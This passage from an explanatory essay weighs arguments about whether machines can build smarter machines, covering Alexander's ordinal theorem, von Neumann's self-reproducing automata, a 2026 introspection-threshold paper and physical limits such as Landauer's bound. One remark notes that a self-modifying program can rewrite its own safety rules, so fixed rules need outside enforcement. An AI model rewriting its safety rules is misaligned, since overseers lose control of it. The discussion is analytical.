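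3. A program that prints only notations is itself a notation, so X knows that P is one.
4. P stands for the smallest ordinal larger than everything on Y's list, which is Y's score.
5. X's score is larger than the ordinal of every notation X knows, including P. X therefore scores higher than Y.

If Y scored ω, for example, X would score at least ω + 1. X doesn't have to run P, which might be far too slow, because reasoning about the code is enough. Choosing Y's design at random doesn't change this ranking. If X knows that the result will be truthful whichever design comes up, it knows that each design is truthful, so it outranks them all.

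The theorem also applies to chains of machines in which each machine builds the next alone, knowing the new machine's code and that it is truthful. The score falls with every generation, and a decreasing sequence of ordinals always ends, so no such chain can go on forever. Alexander compares this to the Knight–Darwin law, the principle that no organism fertilizes itself forever without sometimes crossing with another. The theorem sets no limit on how many generations a chain can last, so it could be very long.

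### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem limits only what a maker can know about its creation. A machine can build its equal by printing an exact copy of itself, which has the same score, without contradicting the theorem, because it can't know that the copy asserts only truths. The logician William Reinhardt showed in 1985 that an ideal machine cannot know both its own code and its own truthfulness. Similarly, a machine that printed every possible program would eventually print one that outranks it, but it couldn't know that this program was truthful.

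The measure is also narrow. Alexander accepts that Y may run much faster than X and be better at solving problems, and suggests that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name for the score than "intelligence". X can score higher than Y without knowing everything Y knows, and Y could still be the better chess player or chemist.

The proof does not cover two makers who each write part of Y's code and keep it secret from the other. Neither knows the whole program, so Y may outrank them both. This exception does not extend to a team that shares all its code. Even with secrecy, if a single machine built both makers and could work out Y's code and truthfulness from theirs, Y would still rank below that machine. In 2019 Alexander cited the theorem as a reason to doubt that machines would design ever more intelligent machines, but did not consider this impossible.

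Y might also learn something after X has built it. Alexander replies that Y will have made only finitely many observations at any moment, so somebody could tell X what they were. This keeps X ahead only if somebody does tell X. If a mathematics professor teaches Y about a larger ordinal and X never hears of it, Y can overtake X.

Alexander's theorem is a valid form of the maker argument, but it applies only to makers who completely understand their machines, and the makers of trained AI systems do not. The developers of a language model have its code and all its weights, but they cannot certify what it will assert, and they know from experience that some of its assertions will be false. They also don't know everything that follows from the code and weights. AlphaZero's makers, for example, could read every number in its network but could not play as well as it did.

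### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

In his 1948 lecture *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann stated the maker argument and then answered it. If machine A can build machine B, he reasoned, A must contain a complete description of B, plus the equipment to carry it out, so we would expect every machine to be simpler than its maker. But living things reproduce without becoming simpler, and over long periods of evolution they have become more complex.

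To resolve this conflict, von Neumann outlined a machine that could reproduce. It floats in a reservoir of loose parts of about a dozen kinds and carries a set of instructions. A constructor builds whatever the instructions describe, and a copier duplicates the instructions without following them. A controller has the constructor build a new machine, then has the copier duplicate the instructions. It puts the copy into the new machine and releases it.

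If the instructions describe the constructor, copier and controller, the new machine will be identical to the old one. The machine uses the instructions once as a plan and once as an object to copy, so they do not need to describe themselves. Such a description would have to contain another description, and so on forever.

Von Neumann saw nothing surprising in a constructor that builds something larger and more complex than itself, because the instructions would be longer too. In his design, random changes can be a source of better instructions. The instructions can include a description of an extra device that plays no part in reproduction. If a random change alters that description, the offspring will carry a different device and pass the change on. Natural selection can then act on the machines as it does on organisms, and later generations can have abilities that none of their ancestors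 had.

Von Neumann inferred that there is a threshold of complexity, or "complication". Below it, machines can build only machines simpler than themselves, but above it they can build equal or more complex ones. His design supports the claim about machines above the threshold. He left some of the constructor's details unfinished, but Pesavento (1995) reports in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* that James Thatcher later completed them. The claim about machines below the threshold is a conjecture. Von Neumann said only that it was "probably" true, and he had no way to measure complication.

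Self-copying alone does not show that a machine is above the threshold. According to the lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, von Neumann considered copying trivial, since even crystals can do it without becoming more complex. He was looking for the minimum complexity that evolution requires. Pesavento notes that Christopher Langton later showed a machine can reproduce without being able to build every other kind of machine.

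Von Neumann's design does not conflict with Alexander's theorem. Such a machine contains a full description of itself, so by Reinhardt's result, if it were also an ideal reasoner, it could not know that everything it asserted was true.

### Learning programs that run out of steam

In *Self-improving AI*, John Storrs Hall (2007) asked whether learning has a similar threshold, above which a program could improve itself without limit. Hall kept this question separate from speed, since a faster machine may only reach its learning limit sooner.

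Fifty years of experience suggested that there was no such level. Douglas Lenat's programs AM and Eurisko had come closest to open-ended learning, but after a promising start they stopped making progress. Many researchers came to call the hope of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy". There was also a theoretical reason for doubt, since a program that makes strong assumptions learns quickly only where they hold, while one that makes weak assumptions is too slow to solve large problems.

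Hall replied that by the same reasoning, evolution should have stopped at single-celled life, because the number of possible variations grows enormously as organisms become more complex. His main counterexample was the scientific community. A single scientist has a limited memory and lifespan and may cling to a mistaken idea, but other scientists can correct the mistake and continue the work. Hall saw no upper bound on what science as a whole can learn. He argued that if engineers can build a machine as capable as a human scientist, they can also build a community of them.

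This is a good reason not to infer a general ceiling from the limits of one learner. It is weaker evidence that learning can go on forever, since there may be a limit that science has not yet reached. Scientists also learn from experiments, so they are not an example of improvement by thought alone.

One of Hall's own forecasts turned out badly. He expected early human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, because automatic programming was then one of the least developed branches of AI. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

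### An introspection threshold for language models

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (July 2026), Zhang, Yuan and Zhang apply von Neumann's idea of a threshold to AI systems that modify themselves. They propose that the threshold is introspection, by which they mean a system's ability to simulate its own operation and use the result to decide what to change.

Zhang and colleagues start from a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene, which guarantees that a program can work with its own source code. The simplest example is a quine, a program that prints its own code. Like von Neumann's machine, it uses a description of itself twice, once as instructions and once as text to copy. Zhang and colleagues construct a program that simulates its own code for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and outputs a modified version of itself.

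They prove that such a program can turn itself into any other program in a finite number of steps, and that every version before the last can still modify itself. In the proof, the program works through possible texts in order until it reaches the right one. This does not establish unlimited self-improvement, because the proof does not show that the program would find a better version in a reasonable time, or recognize it.

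Another of their proofs shows that no general method can decide whether a change to a program is an improvement. Zhang and colleagues deal with this by judging only what the program does within a limited number of steps, much as engineers test a system they cannot prove correct. The program can also rewrite any part of its own code, including any safety rule, so a rule that must never change has to be enforced from outside the program.

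Zhang and colleagues conjecture that introspection is the threshold a system must cross to keep improving itself, though they acknowledge that it would not guarantee better performance. They do prove that a program needs a complete description of itself to work out and make any chosen change to its own code, but the proof assumes that nobody supplies the code from outside. AI developers can give a system its own code, so the proof does not establish a limit on what people and AI systems can achieve together. They also place blind random change below the threshold, although von Neumann's machines could evolve through random changes combined with selection.

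They conclude that current language models have only "quasi-introspection". Models can partly judge whether their own answers are right, but the evidence that they have special access to their own workings is mixed. In one study they review, a model predicted its own behavior better than a second model that had been trained to predict it. Another study, of 21 models, found no such advantage. A model also has far too many weights to read all at once.

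Zhang and colleagues point out that current attempts at self-improvement soon level off, as a model below the threshold would. But a lack of external signals could explain this equally well, just as it could explain why gains faded in the closed training loops. The conjecture is hard to test because Zhang and colleagues, like von Neumann, have no numerical measure of complexity, so they cannot say what level a model would have to reach.

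## Physical limits and physical analogies

Physical laws limit every computer, whoever built it. The best-known limits are so far from what machines do today that they are very little help in predicting how capable machines can become. People also argue by analogy with physical laws, treating intelligence as if it were energy or water, and these arguments are usually much weaker.

### Limits that apply to every computer

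| Limit | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer's bound | energy ≥ *kT* ln 2 per erased bit | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin, about room temperature |
| Signal delay | time ≥ distance / *c* | light travels 10 centimeters in one tick of a 3 GHz clock |
| Bekenstein bound | bits ≤ 2π*RE* / (ħ*c* ln 2) | 1.6 × 10⁴² bits for one kilogram in a one-liter sphere |
| Lloyd's limit | operations per second ≤ 2*E* / (πħ) | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ for one kilogram |

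Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* the temperature in kelvin, *c* the speed of light, ħ the reduced Planck constant, *R* the computer's radius and *E* its total energy, including the energy in its mass.

Landauer's bound covers only operations that lose information. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, recounts that von Neumann wrongly guessed that every logical operation must dissipate this minimum energy. An AND gate loses information because it turns two bits into one, so different inputs can give the same output. A NOT gate is reversible because its output determines its input, and in principle it can run without giving off any heat. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that every computation can use reversible operations alone. Markov reports that superconducting circuits at 4 kelvin have run below Landauer's threshold, though they apparently fail to work at large sizes.

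Signal delay limits how large a computer can be if its parts have to work closely together. The fastest nerve fibers carry signals at roughly 100 meters per second, so a signal takes about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimeters long. Light travels 450 kilometers in that time. A computer the size of a small country could therefore, in principle, send a message from end to end in the time a brain takes to do the same.

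The Bekenstein bound limits how much information a region of a given size and energy can hold. *More than MACs* (2025) estimates that the brain has up to a quadrillion synapses, the connections between brain cells. Even if each synapse stored ten bits, the bound for one kilogram would be more than 10²⁶ times the brain's total.

Lloyd's limit follows from a theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin. A quantum system with average energy *E* needs at least πħ/2*E* seconds to change into a clearly different state. Lloyd set *E* to the full energy in a kilogram of matter, *mc*², about what a 20-megaton bomb releases. Dividing the energy among more logic gates doesn't raise the limit, because each gate then runs proportionally slower.

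Lloyd explains that ordinary laptops are far slower than the physical limit because almost all their energy is in the mass of their particles, where it isn't used for computing, and because they use billions of electrons to record each bit. But small quantum computers already reach this limit for single bits, flipping them as fast as the energy of the flip allows.

### Headroom at 20 watts

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. At body temperature, erasing one bit requires at least 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so 20 watts could power at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second. How far the brain is from this limit depends on how much computing it does, and estimates of that vary widely.

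*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates that the brain performs 5 × 10¹³ to 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. It puts the best AI chips at about 5 × 10¹³, which would make the brain up to a hundred times more efficient. *More than MACs* multiplies the number of synapses by how often brain cells fire, and gets only 3.5 × 10¹² to 3.5 × 10¹³ for the brain. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) has by far the highest estimate, 6.24 × 10¹⁸ high-precision operations per second.

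| Estimate | Operations per second at 20 watts | Erasures allowed per operation |
|---|---|---|
| Brain, *More than MACs* | 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁴ | 10 million to 100 million |
| Brain, *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ | 70,000 to 7 million |
| Brain, *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* | 6 × 10¹⁸ | about 1,100 |
| Best AI chips in 2026 | about 10¹⁵ | about 7 million |

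The brain may therefore be a hundred times as efficient as the best chips, or already behind them, depending on which estimate is right.

The last column does not show how many times more efficient a computer could become, because one operation can erase many bits. The highest estimate assumes 128 bits per operation and attributes only 3 of the brain's watts to computing. On those assumptions, the brain uses 1.26 times the Landauer minimum. The brain could therefore use anywhere from 1.26 to many millions of times the minimum, depending mostly on what counts as an operation.

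Even if the brain were that close to the bound, human ability would not be a ceiling for machines. The bound limits computing per watt, and a machine can use more watts. A 100-megawatt data center draws as much power as five million brains. Power use is also a poor measure of skill, since a chess grandmaster's brain and a beginner's both run on about 20 watts.

### Heat, cost and hard problems

Researchers who study computing hardware expect it to reach other limits much earlier, and they are probably right. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) gives a minimum of about 100 *kT*, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, for each switching event in a reliable circuit, which is about 140 times Landauer's limit. With less energy, thermal noise would cause too many errors, although a neural network can tolerate some.

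*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the floor for today's chip technology far higher, at about 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. It argues that chips are approaching this floor and that further progress will need new devices and materials. But the best AI chips, at 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule, use a fifth of that energy per operation, probably because they work with four-bit numbers, which need much less switching than longer ones. An engineering limit on energy per operation can therefore shift when engineers change the operation, much as the limit on printing chips shifted when they changed the lenses.

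Funding could limit AI progress before physics does. *AI 自我改进的底层逻辑* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, planned to invest up to $205 billion in 2026 and had its first quarter of negative free cash flow. In August, Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, acknowledged that revenue from AI did not yet cover the industry's investment.

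Some problems are so hard that faster hardware barely helps. At 10¹⁵ operations per second and one operation per combination, a program can get through every combination of 74 yes-or-no choices in a year. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, which is more than 10³⁵ times faster, can do the same for 193 choices. This limit applies only to exhaustive search, and better methods often exist.

Other problems are limited by data. Raye points out in *Universal Limits on Intelligence* that in chaotic systems such as the weather, the precision of measurement needed grows exponentially with the length of the forecast. If errors double every two days, forecasting ten days further ahead requires measurements 32 times as precise. Some questions about cause and effect also can't be answered from existing data, so even a superintelligence would have to run experiments. These limits apply to people too, so they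 give no reason to expect machines to stop at the human level.

Each round of self-improvement may also bring a smaller gain than the last. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, describes a program that makes other programs faster. Applied to its own code, it might gain 20% the first time, 3% the second, and soon nothing. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that shrinking gains can still add up without limit, as the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … does. That sum does grow without limit, but it needs 12,367 terms to pass 10, so growth of this kind would be hard to tell from a plateau.

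### The second law and outside power

Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system, roughly its disorder, never decreases. This does not prevent a machine from becoming better organized than its maker left it, because the law allows entropy to fall in a system that exchanges energy with its surroundings. A refrigerator turns water into ice, which is more orderly, by releasing heat into the kitchen. A computer is not isolated either, since it takes in electricity and data and gives off heat.

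Under the second law, creating order requires a minimum amount of energy, which Landauer's bound gives. Suppose an AI model has a trillion weights of 16 bits each. Setting every bit once, from a random starting state, requires at least 46 billionths of a joule. Training changes the weights many times, but even a million complete rewrites would need only about a twentieth of a joule. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) notes that large training runs use megawatt-hours, and one megawatt-hour is 3.6 billion joules. The second law therefore allows a machine to become far more organized, and the minimum energy required is negligible.

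*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) compares a self-improving AI, which would need computing resources, power and data, to a living thing that takes energy and materials from its surroundings. The article still predicts that people will remain responsible for major improvements in AI for the foreseeable future, because it is hard to make all the parts of such a system work together. That difficulty is a better reason for skepticism than the second law of thermodynamics.

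The second law has also served as an argument for intelligent machines. Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, imagined an engineer who wants to raise ore from a mine but isn't strong enough. The engineer uses pistons and ropes to connect the ore to a process that increases entropy anyway, so that the ore rises as the process runs. Ashby proposed to solve problems similarly, by building a machine that could come to rest only once it had found a solution. The comparison shows how a weak person can direct a strong process, but not that such a machine would solve a given problem in a reasonable time.

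### Self-improvement as perpetual motion

Yampolskiy compares self-improvement to a perpetual motion machine. He suggests that intelligence can be seen as a computational resource, like time and space, and that producing more of it would then be impossible "for the same reason" as perpetual motion, which violates the conservation of energy. This is one of many objections he collected, and he later wrote that he leaned toward expecting runaway self-improvement.

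Energy is conserved, so one place can gain it only if another loses it. There is no known conservation law for intelligence. The theorem known as "conservation of information" does not provide one, since it concerns blind searches. Teachers keep their knowledge when their students learn it, and copying a chess program does not weaken the original. Computing resources are not conserved either. Chip factories use energy and materials to add to the world's supply every year, and the conservation of energy does not limit how much computing can be done with each joule.

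Yampolskiy also offers a proof that does not depend on physics. Suppose a program cannot solve a certain problem, then rewrites itself and solves it. Since the program made the changes itself, they were part of its way of solving the problem, so it could solve the problem all along, which is a contradiction. But the proof uses "can" to mean both being able to do something now and being able to learn to do it. A child who cannot read today may be able to learn, and treating the two meanings as the same would imply that nobody could ever learn anything.

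Others use the comparison with perpetual motion more carefully. *The perpetual motion machine of AI-generated data and the distraction of ChatGPT-as-scientist* (2023) applies it only to "a trivial cycle of information processing", which cannot produce new information. It gives AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of a cycle that works. AlphaFold2 improved by training on its own predictions, but these were for real proteins, so the data still contained information from nature. Huxiu likewise compares only closed loops to perpetual motion, and allows that a system with outside sources of information could improve. Both arguments are about missing information, and the data processing inequality supports them without thermodynamics.

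In Eric Holloway's fable in Mind Matters, an inventor is selling a "perpetual innovation machine", and the king asks whether invention itself must someday end. His adviser replies that the limit applies only to machines, and that people may not be machines. But the laws of thermodynamics apply to brains as well as computers. If they prevented machines from having new ideas, they would prevent people from having them too, so any reason to exempt people would have to come from outside physics.

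### Can a stream rise above its source?

According to an old proverb, a stream cannot rise above its source. Applied to machines, this means that their intelligence comes from people and must be lower than human intelligence. In The Technium, Kevin Kelly describes a similar image, in which genius leaks downward as a creator pours it into "a lesser vessel".

The proverb is not even true of all water. A hydraulic ram is a pump with no motor that lifts part of a stream above the stream's own level. Water runs down a pipe and builds up speed until a valve slams shut. The sudden pressure forces some of the water up a second pipe, then the valve reopens and the cycle repeats. The share of the water that reaches the top is:

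share lifted = efficiency × fall / lift

Suppose the ram sits 2 meters below the source and delivers water 10 meters above itself, or 8 meters above the source. At 60% efficiency, it delivers 0.6 × 2 / 10 = 12% of the water. Of every 100 liters, 12 reach the top and 88 run off at the bottom. The 100 liters release about 1,960 joules as they fall to the ram. Lifting 12 liters takes about 1,180 joules, and the remaining 780 or so become heat and noise, so the ram conserves energy.

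The proverb that a stream cannot rise higher than its source is true of water that flows without a pump. With a hydraulic ram, it is still true of the stream's average height, but part of the water can rise above the source. Selection among many candidates has a similar result, since most of Ashby's random chess rules would be terrible but a few could be better than any the designer knew. The ram shows only that the proverb is not a law of nature. Because intelligence is not water, evidence that machines can exceed their makers has to come from machines.

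### Four questions to ask

We can test any argument from physical law about machines by asking what quantity the law limits, in what units, for what system, and how far away the limit is. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* requires similar details, such as where a system's boundary lies, for any comparison of two systems' energy efficiency. It calls limits on Landauer's scale "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware".

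*The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* (2026) uses Landauer's bound well. It concerns hardware for robots that plan by predicting how their surroundings will change. At each step, the planner overwrites its description of one moment with a description of the next. If the old description cannot be fully recovered from the new one, information is lost, and the step must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat for each lost bit. A step that loses 1,000 bits at 300 kelvin must release at least 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules.

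The paper then gives a more realistic floor, based on the energy a chip needs to charge and discharge its gates. For a gate with a capacitance of 10⁻¹⁶ farads at 0.7 volts, that is about 4.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per switch, some 17,000 times Landauer's minimum for one bit. Here is how its argument compares with the one about perpetual motion:

| Question | Robot planner | Self-improvement as perpetual motion |
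|---|---|---|
| What quantity? | heat released per planning step | intelligence |
| In what units? | joules | none |
| For what system? | a memory that overwrites each description with the next | any self-improving program, without counting its outside power and data |
| How far away? | a factor of about 17,000 per bit, for the gate above | nobody can say without units |

The planner's bound is sound partly because it limits only energy, not how well the robot plans. The perpetual motion argument fails all four questions.

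Some arguments pass only part of the test. Raye lists Landauer's bound, the Bekenstein bound and the speed of light among the limits on a superintelligence, but does not calculate how far away they are. Raye also concedes that better use of the computers already on Earth could produce "absurd amounts of knowledge". Holloway's argument for "peak AI" starts with a measurable quantity, the size of a transistor, but draws a conclusion about what AI can do. What AI can do also depends on how many chips people build and how good their programs are, so a limit on transistor size is not a limit on AI.

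### When optimists borrow from physics

Optimists make similar mistakes, most often by treating Moore's law as a law of nature. Lloyd called it "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature", and saw no particular reason why it should continue. The futurist Ray Kurzweil went further in a talk quoted by Mind Matters, saying it is "the nature of evolution that it accelerates" and that its powers grow exponentially. No law of physics or biology requires this. Holloway gives the counterexample of a road trip from Maryland toward Britain, which makes steady progress until it reaches the Atlantic.

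Koomey's law, the observation that computing's energy efficiency doubles about every 1.57 years, shows how such a trend differs from a physical law. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* reports that the energy per operation has fallen by more than 12 orders of magnitude since the 1940s. If the best AI chips kept up this pace, they would reach Landauer's minimum energy for one bit in about 36 years. After that, Koomey's law would fail unless chips used reversible operations, while Landauer's bound would still hold.

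According to Huxiu, Sekhon compared AI that designs better AI to steam engines that people used to build the next generation of steam engines. This is a fair example of machines helping to make better machines, but steam engines also had a limit on their efficiency. No heat engine can turn more than a fraction 1 − *T*(cold) / *T*(hot) of its heat into work. With steam at 450 kelvin and surroundings at 300 kelvin, the limit is one third for every generation of engine.

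Yampolskiy reasonably argues that physical limits may be too far away to affect an intelligence explosion. He also suggests that the limits might recede, because physical constants could be changing, and compares this to a universe that expands too fast for a traveler to reach its edge. He names no constant and gives no rate of change, so this argument does no better on the four questions than the one about perpetual motion.

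Engineers may never close the distance to a physical limit. Lloyd warns that there is "no guarantee that these limits will ever be attained", however ingenious designers become. To reach 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, they would have to use all the energy in a kilogram of matter for computing, while controlling its exact physical state and keeping out every disturbance.
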